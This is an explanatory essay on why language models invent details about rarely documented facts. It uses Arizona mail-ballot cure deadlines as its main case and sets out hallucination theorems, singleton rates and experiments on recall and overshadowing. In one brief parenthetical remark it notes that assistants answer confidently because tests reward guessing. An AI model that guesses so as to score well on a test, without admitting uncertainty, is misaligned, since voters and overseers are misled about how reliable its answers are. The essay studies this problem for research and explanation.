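# Why language models invent details where authoritative sources are scarce, with election procedures as the main case

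## What hallucination means and when sources are scarce

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do the summaries above Google's search results. The models answer common questions well, but they also produce statements that sound right and are false, or that have no basis in any source. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, reports a strong link between how rarely a fact appears in the text a model learned from and how often the model hallucinates about it. The rules for voting in the United States are a hard case, even though people write about American elections all the time.

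### One question and four wrong answers

Suppose a voter in Maricopa County, Arizona, mailed in a ballot for the general election of 3 November 2026, and officials found that the signature on the envelope did not match the one on the voter's registration record. How long did the voter have to fix the mismatch?

Election officials call this repair "curing" the ballot, and it is needed fairly often. Arizona set aside 55,010 mail ballots for curing in 2024, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025). The states that could supply figures set aside 585,457 in total and ended up rejecting 270,753.

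The right answer was Sunday 8 November, the fifth calendar day after the election. The state code, in a section the Arizona Legislature publishes online as *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system*, gives the voter until the fifth *business* day, which would have been Tuesday 10 November. But in February 2024 the legislature passed an act whose section 22 overrides the code for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and sets the deadline at the fifth calendar day whenever a federal office is on the ballot. The override is outside the code section, so someone who reads only the code gets the wrong date. The same count applied to the 21 July primary, as the title of the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26* (2026) shows.

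A chatbot could have got this wrong by inventing details that are not in Section 16-550, such as a ten-day deadline and a requirement to send in a notarised form.

It could also have given a real rule from the wrong place. Florida's statutes let a voter cure a mail ballot until 5 p.m. on the second day after the election. A Maricopa voter who believed that rule applied would have given up on Thursday evening, with three days still left to fix the ballot. The Movement Advancement Project's *Ballot & Signature Cure Availability* lists 18 states that do not require officials to let voters correct such errors. A rule from one of those states could have done more damage by persuading the voter that nothing could be done.

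Arizona's period was five business days before the 2024 act and will be again after 2026, as Axios' *Bipartisan compromise avoids election deadline crisis* (2024) reported when the act passed. In between, five business days is wrong for federal elections. Bureauify, a private website with step-by-step guides to official procedures, still gave that period on a Maricopa County page marked as checked in June 2026, though the page advises readers to confirm the deadline with the county. A voter who relied on the page and turned up on Monday 9 November was a day late.

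The fourth kind of error is omission. "You have until Sunday" was correct for a voter with a mismatched signature, but a voter who forgot to sign the envelope could miss the deadline by relying on it, because section 16-550 lets that voter add the signature only until 7 p.m. on election day. The five-day period for mismatched signatures also doesn't apply to a local election with no federal office on the ballot, where the limit is the third business day.

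Which of these are hallucinations depends on the definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods and mentions a common alternative, output that has no grounding in the training data or the user's prompt. The notarised form is a hallucination under both definitions. So is the Florida deadline, which is a real rule but is false of Maricopa County, and no source attaches it to Arizona. The outdated answer is a hallucination only under the first definition, because it was false in November 2026 but grounded in older Arizona texts. The omission is not strictly a hallucination, because everything the answer states is true.

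Kalai and colleagues also separate errors that contradict the user's prompt from errors that contradict the training data or the outside world. In their example of the first kind, a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word in the prompt. Wrong answers to voting questions nearly always contradict the outside world, and they are harder to spot because the voter cannot check them by rereading the question.

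Audits of chatbots count all four kinds of mistake anyway, because a voter who misses the deadline loses the vote whether the chatbot invented the wrong date or took it from another state or an earlier year. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by an organisation that works on election administration, checked factual claims against official state sources, regardless of where a false claim originated, and coded incompleteness separately. In one round it found no factual errors but many incomplete answers, so an audit confined to hallucinations would have found nothing wrong.

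### Where a model's answer comes from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model better predicts an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned which sentences are likely. Likely sentences are often true, but pretraining rewards likelihood rather than truth. Kalai and colleagues prove that well-trained base models should be expected to make some errors even if every training document is correct. For facts that follow no pattern, they tie the error rate to the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text.

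Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that people or other programs rate highly. Reducing hallucinations is often one of the aims. The model also develops its habits about when to answer and when to hold back during this stage.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. Nobody can correct a deadline in the weights as they would in a database. This knowledge also stops at the date when developers collected the training text, so text that ended in 2023 could include Arizona's five-business-day rule but not the later override.

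Retrieval is the usual way around that limit. Software runs a search, usually of the web, and gives the model the resulting pages along with the question. The answer then depends heavily on which pages the search returns. A search that returns section 22 of the 2024 act leads to the correct date, a Sunday, but one that returns only the code section leads to the wrong date, a Tuesday, even though the code section is an official page.

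A model can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to give the one detail it cannot support. For example, the answer "Arizona allows a few days after the election; ask your county recorder for the exact date" leaves out the deadline but still helps the voter. The Arizona Secretary of State's notice also refers voters with further questions to their county recorder or elections office. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it is useless.

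To abstain sensibly, a model needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If it has no information about a person's birthday and gives every day of the year the same small probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but any day it names will almost certainly be wrong. Good calibration is useful because a model that can distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones can withhold the weak ones.

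### What makes a domain low-resource

An authoritative source is a text by the body that makes or administers a rule, or a text that someone updates to match it. A low-resource domain is a subject with few such texts, or few that are repeated, current and findable. This definition covers several situations that need different remedies.

Sometimes very little has been written about a procedure. The ACLU of Arizona's *What is ballot curing?* explains that voters in Maricopa and Pima counties can track their ballots on their county recorders' websites. The state also runs a general portal. Each county has to describe how its own tracking page works, and hardly anyone else has a reason to.

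In other cases the text exists, but almost nobody repeats it. Badhe and colleagues describe web text as heavily skewed, with a small fraction of facts appearing constantly and most appearing rarely. They call the rare facts long-tail knowledge. These include local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts, on which models often hallucinate even when they do well on bar exam questions. Section 22 of the 2024 act is an example. Many pages explain what ballot curing is, but far fewer have reason to repeat the one sentence that set Arizona's deadline for three years.

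Texts can also change or contradict one another, as they do in Arizona. In February 2026 the Arizona Legislature passed *House Bill 2022* (2026), which moved the primary to July. Section 9 of the act states that the cure period is unchanged and that the 2024 override still applies. Yet the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2022*, a summary of the bill by House research staff, states that the bill moves the signature-curing deadline to seven calendar days for general elections with a federal office. It cites section 1 of the act, which concerns provisional ballots, the ones that officials set aside until they have confirmed that the voter is eligible. A person or search tool that used only official Arizona pages could therefore find three different rules for November 2026, giving voters five business days, five calendar days or seven calendar days. Five business days and seven calendar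 days end on the same Tuesday, which is the wrong deadline, so the two rules could seem to confirm each other.

Even when a good text exists, it can be hard to find. Search engines and developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page but do not fill in forms as a voter does. A state's polling place lookup tool, for example, returns the location only after the voter enters personal details, and States United points out that a chatbot cannot determine the location from precinct maps without knowing the voter's address. When good pages do not appear in search results, poor or planted ones can rise to the top. Researchers call such a search topic a data void.

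A scarcity of sources on a topic is a separate problem from low-resource languages, which have little written text available for training. Badhe and colleagues name Amharic and Sepedi as languages in which models perform much worse. The Maricopa question is in English, which has plenty of training text, but few sources contain the fact it asks for. Badhe and colleagues place both problems under long-tail knowledge, but they treat linguistic sparsity as a separate dimension from specialised subjects and facts that change over time. A question can involve all three, as when someone asks about the Maricopa deadline in Amharic.

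### The layers of US election rules

More than 158 million people cast ballots that counted in the 2024 US general election. The coverage was enormous, but very little of it helps answer a question about one county's deadline. A subject can be among the most discussed in the world even though each of its practical details appears on only one official page. In the United States, this results from how the country divides the work of running elections.

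The Constitution and federal statutes settle some aspects of federal elections, but states hold most of the legal authority and local offices do most of the administration. In Arizona, the legislature sets the cure period, while the county recorder compares signatures, contacts voters and provides ballot tracking. Counties are divided into precincts, small voting districts that can determine where a person votes on election day and which local contests appear on the ballot. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission says that policies and practices vary widely "across and sometimes within states" and change constantly.

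Its survey for 2024 gives an idea of the spread. Among the 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia, 43 allowed voters to cure mail ballots, 36 used drop boxes and 18 demanded an excuse from anyone who wanted to vote by mail. North Dakota does not require voters to register at all. (The figure of 43 is compatible with the Movement Advancement Project's lower count of 32 states and the District of Columbia. The Project counts places that *require* officials to offer a chance to cure, and the Commission's survey includes the territories and asks only whether voters could do it.)

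The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) reports 6,461 local jurisdictions with 95,815 voting locations. The number of jurisdictions depends on how each state chose to report. Texas appears as 254 counties, Wisconsin as 1,851 cities, towns and villages, and Alaska as a single jurisdiction. Michigan reports by its 83 counties, although 1,520 local jurisdictions carry out most of the election work there, according to the Commission's *The History, Evolution, and Future Directions* (2025). Counting those instead of the counties would bring the national total to nearly 7,900.

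States United notes that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first. For some time afterward, that office's page may be the only correct one, while older pages all give the old deadline.

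## Why facts that appear once in training get guessed

A rule that only one county office publishes may appear in a model's training text once or never. Although nobody can list the missing rules, researchers can estimate their number from the text itself, and they have used that estimate to work out how often a newly pretrained model should be expected to make things up.

### Estimating what a sample missed

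Suppose someone reads 5,000 statements about county voting rules, drawn at random from everything people write on the subject. To estimate the chance that the next statement will concern a county that has not come up yet, they can take the share of the 5,000 statements whose county appears exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's.

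This works because each of the 5,000 statements can be treated as if it were the next one. If its county appears nowhere in the other 4,999, the statement would have been new to someone who had read only those. That happens exactly when the county appears once in the whole pile. The share of statements that meet this condition is therefore a good guide to whether statement 5,001 will be about a new county.

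The estimate holds for any distribution of topics, and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Kalai and colleagues use a formula from earlier statisticians, which gives a 99% probability that an estimate from a sample of 5,000 is within about 8 percentage points of the truth.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives two reasons to expect many facts to appear only once, even in a training text the size of the web. First, developers work to remove duplicate pages. Second, in text where a few subjects get most of the attention, the share of items that appear once often stays about the same as the collection grows, because a larger collection also brings in new rare items.

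### Why a calibrated model must hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary when nobody could work it out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. By contrast, the inequality 572 < 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it.

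The theorem concerns arbitrary facts in an idealised world where the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, and nothing changes over time. It also assumes that the model produces text without a prompt and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Among the statements missing from the training text, there is no evidence that any one is more likely to be true than another.

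They also assume that the model is calibrated. Here, that means the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability of appearing in real text. Training a model to predict text well naturally leads to this kind of calibration.

Now suppose that 20% of real statements on a subject are ones that the training text missed. A calibrated model has to spend about 20% of its output on statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. The Good–Turing estimate then replaces the unknown 20% with something a developer can count, the singleton rate: the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. (Kalai and Vempala call these facts monofacts.) With at least 99% probability,

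hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last term is tiny for a real model. The third is harder to satisfy than it looks. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and 300/364 is 0.82, so the guarantee loses 82 percentage points. This version of the theorem works for lunches and made-up citations, which have an enormous number of false variants, but it guarantees very little about dates.

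### From writing answers to judging them

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues mostly removes that problem, and it also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". It does so by comparing the task of producing a valid answer with the task of judging whether someone else's answer is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that would do badly at judging must also do badly at producing valid answers.

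A language model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its error rate on a test of telling valid answers from wrong ones. Half the test items are valid answers from the training distribution, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can be scored on this test because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. An answer is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

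The factor of two comes from two kinds of mistake on the test. The first is accepting a wrong answer. Each wrong answer the model accepts has at least twice as much weight in the model's own output as in the test, so the model also produces it often. The second is rejecting a right answer because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the answers below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. There are few right answers, and each one below the threshold has a low probability, so they account for only a little of that total and the rest goes to wrong answers.

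For arbitrary facts, the model has an even chance of failing the test whenever the training text never gave the answer. What the model learned cannot depend on an answer it never saw, so the proof can treat the right answer as if it were picked at random after training. The model's expected error on that question is then one half, and twice that is one. Summed over all the unseen questions, the error rate comes to the share of questions that the training text left unanswered, which the singleton rate estimates.

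The full result applies to questions whose correct answers are drawn independently and uniformly from a list of possibilities. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- *sr* is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. Statements of "I don't know" don't count as answers.
- *2/E* allows for the fact that a guess is sometimes right. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".
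- *(35 + 6 ln N)/√N* allows for luck in the sample, where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm.
- *δ* (delta) measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the gap between the share of the training distribution that the model rates above 1/E and the share of its own output that it rates above 1/E.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the gap were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by one common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made such a simple change already.

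Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N, where M is the *largest* number of wrong answers that any question has. That model memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear once (the singletons), and guesses only where it saw nothing. It therefore gets the singletons right, and their frequency indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text. Real models often fail to retain singletons, which adds errors that the theorem leaves out.

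### An invented example with 3,000 counties

Suppose there are 3,000 counties, each with one arbitrary rule, and a training text that contains 5,000 statements of those rules. All the numbers here are invented. The text states the rules of 1,000 counties once each. The other 4,000 statements cover another 500 counties, an average of eight times each. The text never mentions the remaining 1,500 counties.

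The singleton rate is 1,000/5,000, or 20%, so the Good–Turing estimate gives about a 20% chance that the next statement will concern one of the 1,500 missing counties. These are half of all counties, but they account for only about a fifth of new statements because people rarely write about them.

Voters' questions are not spread across counties the way the training text is, though. If voters in every county ask equally often, half of all questions concern a rule the model has never seen. Suppose each rule has ten equally likely versions, so a guess is wrong nine times in ten. Even a model that remembers everything it read then answers 45% of questions wrong. The figure would be 18% if questions were distributed like the text, as the theorem assumes. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because populous counties have both more voters and more coverage. With questions spread equally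 across counties, a model that also failed to retain the rules it saw once would have to guess on 2,500 of every 3,000 questions instead of 1,500.

With only 5,000 statements, the theorem guarantees nothing. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the allowance for luck is (35 + 51)/71, or 1.22. This means subtracting 122 percentage points from a singleton rate of 20%. The example therefore illustrates only the estimate. The table compares it with a second invented case, in which 20% of 50 million statements about birthdays are singletons.

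| Percentage points | 5,000 county statements | 50 million birthday statements |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20 | 20 |
| Minus 2/E | 22 (9 wrong answers) | 0.5 (364 wrong answers) |
| Minus allowance for luck | 122 | 2.0 |
| Guaranteed error rate if δ is 0 | none | 17.5 |

For the birthdays, the upper bound is 20.1%, so the most accurate calibrated model would have an error rate between 17.5% and 20.1%. For the counties, more text would reduce the allowance for luck, to 20 percentage points at about 300,000 statements. But there would still be no guarantee, because there are only nine possible wrong answers.

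### Experiments that vary how often facts repeat

Nobody outside the developers can count the singletons in a commercial model's training text, so researchers have tested the idea on models they trained themselves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, started with a bigram model, one of the simplest language models, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. Then they had the model generate 10,000 records and counted the ones that matched no real film.

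The share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%, half as fast as the singleton rate. This is still compatible with the theorem's bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned four small pretrained models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, training them further on 10,000 invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower singleton rates, the models again hallucinated less and also learned faster.

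Next they tried to break the link by repeating a random 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. With a singleton rate of about 28%, this made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. But on the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and repeating examples early in training reduced them by only 8–10%.

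I don't expect the 40% reduction to carry over to voters' questions. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by letting the model generate biographies of anyone, and a model can improve on that measure by sticking to people whose details it has learned well. A voter asks about a specific county, so the model can't improve its answer this way. When Miao and Kearns asked for a particular person's details, repetition left the error rate roughly unchanged. The experiments are still relevant to removing duplicates, a routine step in preparing training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton by reducing ten copies of a county's notice to one.

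### Which election rules are arbitrary

A model can work out some of what a voter needs from general rules. Federal general elections fall on the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so a model can calculate the date for any year. Given Arizona's deadline of five calendar days after an election, it can also calculate that the deadline for an election on Tuesday 3 November is Sunday 8 November.

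Arizona's legislature set a cure deadline of five calendar days, but it could just as well have chosen another number, or business days. Florida's chose two days, and a model can't work out from any general principle which state chose which. But Arizona's deadline applies in every county, so a model needs to learn it only once. In that respect, the invented example is too pessimistic about cure deadlines. It better fits details that each county or town decides for itself, such as where the drop boxes are, when the office is open and how the ballot-tracking page works.

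Many rules can be partly inferred from the training data. A model that has never seen a particular county's office hours can still guess that the office is open on weekday mornings, and it will usually be right. Kalai and Vempala's main theorem does not account for such guesses, because it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) add a middle category to the theory for statements that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out. They call this category the frontier, and it interests them because scientific discoveries come from it.

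On the frontier, a model makes right and wrong guesses in a fixed ratio. If its guesses have on average a one in four chance of being true, it makes three false statements for every true one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory on two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In one task, they trained the models on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024, then asked for the formulas of materials added later. They counted a training example as a singleton if no other example had the same combination of chemical elements. Models trained on more singletons got more new materials right, even when the researchers kept the variety of the training data fixed. They also tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the 2024 database, where its correct discoveries and hallucinations rose together. When they ran the later stage of training over the same examples three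 or five times, miscalibration grew with the singleton rate and the gain from extra singletons disappeared.

A voter who gets one plausible deadline usually can't check it the way a chemist can check a list of candidate formulas and discard the bad ones. Wrong guesses are hardest to spot when they resemble rules that exist somewhere.

### Where the argument weakens

The theorems are about base models, but people ask assistants their questions. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is not inevitable in general. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem does not rule this out because the program is miscalibrated, answering "I don't know" far more often than such answers appear in the training text. The 2025 theorem allows for abstention, but a calibrated model abstains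 only about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, and people who write about voting deadlines seldom write that they don't know them.

This is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, conclude that a well-aligned model should be *poorly* calibrated. That sounds like bad news for the kind of calibration that lets a model withhold its weak answers, but the word is doing two jobs. An assistant can estimate correctly that a deadline has a 10% chance of being right, and then decline to give it. Its confidence is well calibrated, and its output no longer matches the text it learned from. (Why assistants so often answer anyway has a good deal to do with tests that reward guessing.)

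Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that making a model miscalibrated isn't enough to eliminate hallucinations. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that unseen statements all look alike, but drop the assumption that the model is calibrated. Under these conditions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data almost certainly gives some to false ones. If it spreads its guesses widely, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on a single guess, that guess is almost certainly wrong. To avoid this, the model must assert only what was in its training data. When it never saw a county's rule, it has to abstain or look the rule up.

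The argument is also weak where a question has few plausible wrong answers. With a yes-or-no question, E is 1, so the term 2/E is 2 and the argument no longer guarantees any errors, though models still make them. A separate theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers multiple choice without abstention and doesn't assume calibration. Under it, a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones is wrong at least half the time on yes-or-no questions. Partial knowledge lowers that error rate. For example, a model that always answered that officials must let voters cure their mail ballots would be wrong for 18 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

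Singletons don't account for every hallucination. Books and articles are mentioned often, on authors' websites and in other people's references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the *Nature* version that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. Models can get election rules wrong for the same reason, even when many pages repeat them. The theorems also assume that everything in the training text is true and stays true, but Arizona's cure deadline changed.

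## How rare facts are stored, lost and replaced by common ones

A language model can fail to give a rule that was in its training text. The theorems about the singleton rate mostly don't address this problem. Real models store some rare facts badly, fail to recall others they have stored, and often produce a more common fact instead.

### Accuracy rises with repetition

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in a trivia test. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

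The counts overstate how many documents state the fact. In a sample of 300 documents that the method picked out, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may include only three or four that do.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether questions about rare facts are just harder. They trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them. It made little difference on questions that had few, because the model was already bad at those. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

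Each appearance of a fact in the training data shifts the model's weights slightly towards reproducing it. A rare fact produces few of these shifts, and Badhe and colleagues describe how later training on common material can overwrite them.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject was. On the 4,000 of their 14,000 questions with the least popular subjects, three models of increasing size answered 15%, 16% and 19% correctly. The larger models' advantage came mostly from questions about popular subjects.

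Kandpal and colleagues were slightly more hopeful about size, since larger models did better on rare facts in their tests. But they extrapolated that BLOOM would need about 10¹⁸ weights, more than five million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They also expected little from collecting more web text, because five independently assembled training collections covered the same facts well and the same facts badly. A county notice missing from one collection is therefore probably missing from the others.

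### Larger models store more than they can recall

Newer models do much better than those results suggested, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and measured storage and recall separately.

To test storage, the researchers gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact and checked whether the model could supply it. To test recall, they took the passage away and asked four questions, covering two wordings and two directions. One question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got all four right in most of its attempts.

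GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer immediately. They did better with reasoning, meaning text they generated before the final answer. The table applies the percentages for Gemini 3 Pro to 100 facts from the most-read fifth of pages and 100 from the least-read fifth.

| Out of 100 facts (Gemini 3 Pro) | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
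|---|---|---|
| Not stored | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Stored and recalled directly | 84 | 60 |
| Stored, recalled only with reasoning | 11 | 19 |
| Stored but not recalled | 4 | 16 |

On this test, most of the trouble with rare facts is in recall. I would not apply the 95% figure to county election rules, though. Other websites copy and paraphrase even obscure Wikipedia pages, and Calderon and colleagues kept only facts that do not change over time. A county's notice about this year's deadline is not copied as widely, and the deadline can change, so a model could fail to store a much larger share of such rules.

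The recall test also requires more than voters' questions usually do. GPT-5 got 82.9% of the stored facts right when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. Voters ask what their county's deadline is, and rarely ask which county has a particular deadline.

### Why one wording is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, always giving the birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in that order. They trained a small model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and asked it about the other half.

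The model got 9.7% right. It had trained on the biographies 540 times, so a lack of repetition was not the cause. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. It was 41% with five wordings in a fixed sentence order, and 70% with one set of sentences in five different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography per person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the words immediately before it. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta". It had not linked the employer to the person's name, which is all the model is given in a question. With five varied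 biographies per person, the classifier could read all six details as soon as the name appeared.

Something similar could happen with election notices. If forty websites copy a county's notice word for word, the model trains on forty repetitions of one wording. The sentence in section 22 of Arizona's 2024 act is also likely to appear mostly in the legislature's own words. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) adapted the same invented biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* and also treat varied wording as crucial for learning a fact in a usable form.

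Real training conditions are less harsh than those in this experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others. By analogy, the many pages about Maricopa County could help a model use a smaller county's notice if the notice follows a similar pattern.

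Calderon and colleagues changed the wording of questions and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. Allen-Zhu and Li changed the wording of the training text instead. Both results can hold, because a model has probably seen a Wikipedia fact in several forms by the time it is asked about it.

### When the right answer is inside the model

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for right answers inside models that had just given wrong ones. A language model processes a question through a series of layers, and the last layer scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ruscio and Thompson gave 500 questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When a model's highest-scoring token was wrong, they searched its middle layers for the first token of the right answer. They called that token readable if it scored higher there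 than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

The simplest method of reading the layers found the right answer in 23–42% of failures. Two other methods gave 33–43% and 27–31%, and a control trained on random labels gave 10–15%. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures. So in a substantial minority of failures, the model held some evidence for the right answer. In the rest, the model may never have stored the fact, or the methods may have missed it.

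In 67–82% of failures, the model's average internal state already favoured the wrong answer over the right one, and this preference was correlated with how common a token is in ordinary text. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the component associated with frequency, they corrected only 2–5% of failures. Strengthening the signal for the right answer to the level typical of successful answers worked far better. It made the right first token the model's top choice in 83–92% of failures, although only 31–38% of the full answers were then correct. This method helps diagnose failures but can't fix them in practice, because the researcher has to know the right answer in order to strengthen its signal.

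Sometimes the same model answered a question correctly in one prompt layout and incorrectly in another. Copying the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one restored the right first token in 56–89% of such cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. For these facts, the prompt's layout determined whether enough of the stored information reached the last layer.

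The software can also lose a rare answer when it picks the next token. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing at random among the rest. Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those discarded, in which case asking again will not produce it.

### How common facts displace rare ones

When recall fails, a language model usually gives a plausible answer. Asked who wrote a paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a different and much more famous paper on scaling laws. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* to illustrate what they call knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

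In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on invented events, with five in Dubai for every one in Istanbul. The models tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. All the training statements were consistent with one another, so bad data could not explain the error.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens. Each common sequence had a rarer partner that shared most of its tokens but had a different ending, and the common ones outnumbered the rare ones by anything from 2:1 to 100:1. They then measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rare sequence, divided by how often it gave that ending correctly to the common sequence. This relative hallucination rate, R, followed

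R = α × log(P / P꜀)

where P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P꜀ are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the ratio by a given factor always adds the same amount to R. If R were 20% at 2:1 and 40% at 10:1, for example, it would be 60% at 50:1. (These percentages are invented, and the formula has to break down before R gets much above 100%.) A modest imbalance can therefore do a lot of the damage.

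R also rose with model size, and when the words that distinguished the rare case made up a smaller part of the prompt. The formula, with constants fitted to the artificial sequences, predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents support a fact, but overshadowing depends on how many support a competing fact. Even when hundreds of pages state a rule, a model can still replace it with a similar rule that appears on tens of thousands.

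The model sometimes still stores the rarer fact. Zhang and colleagues hid the overlooked word from the model, noted which answers became likely without it, and subtracted that tendency from its normal output. On their questions about the dates of events, this raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 41.4% to 65%.

### A small place gets a bigger place's rule

Zhang and colleagues did not test legal rules or jurisdictions, so applying their law to elections is an inference, but the fit is close. In the question "How many days does a voter in La Paz County, Arizona, have to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot?", only the place name would change for a voter elsewhere in the country. The name is a small part of the prompt, and pages about other places far outnumber pages about La Paz County.

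If overshadowing applies here, the model should often answer with a rule from a place that people write about more, such as Florida's two days, or with the most common period nationally. For details that counties set themselves, a voter in La Paz County might get Maricopa County's ballot-tracking instructions. An old version of a rule could also overshadow a new one. Pages that give the five business days in Arizona's code probably outnumber pages that mention the temporary override, so the model would be more likely to give the outdated deadline.

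Mallen and colleagues noticed that when a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" when asked for a colour. Questions about the length of cure periods are of this type, since most last only a few days. Badhe and colleagues also cite studies showing a similar pattern, in which models projected Western norms onto other cultures.

If the inference is right, models should give Maricopa's rules for small counties much more often than they give small counties' rules for Maricopa. A tester could check this by recording which real rule, if any, each wrong answer matches.

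Even that would not prove overshadowing, because a model that never stored La Paz's rule could make the same mistake by guessing from similar places. Calderon and colleagues' storage test could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model can complete the county's notice from its opening lines but gives Maricopa's rule when a voter asks, the local rule was stored but displaced. If it can't complete the notice, it probably needs to look up the rule.

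### The dispute over scale and reasoning

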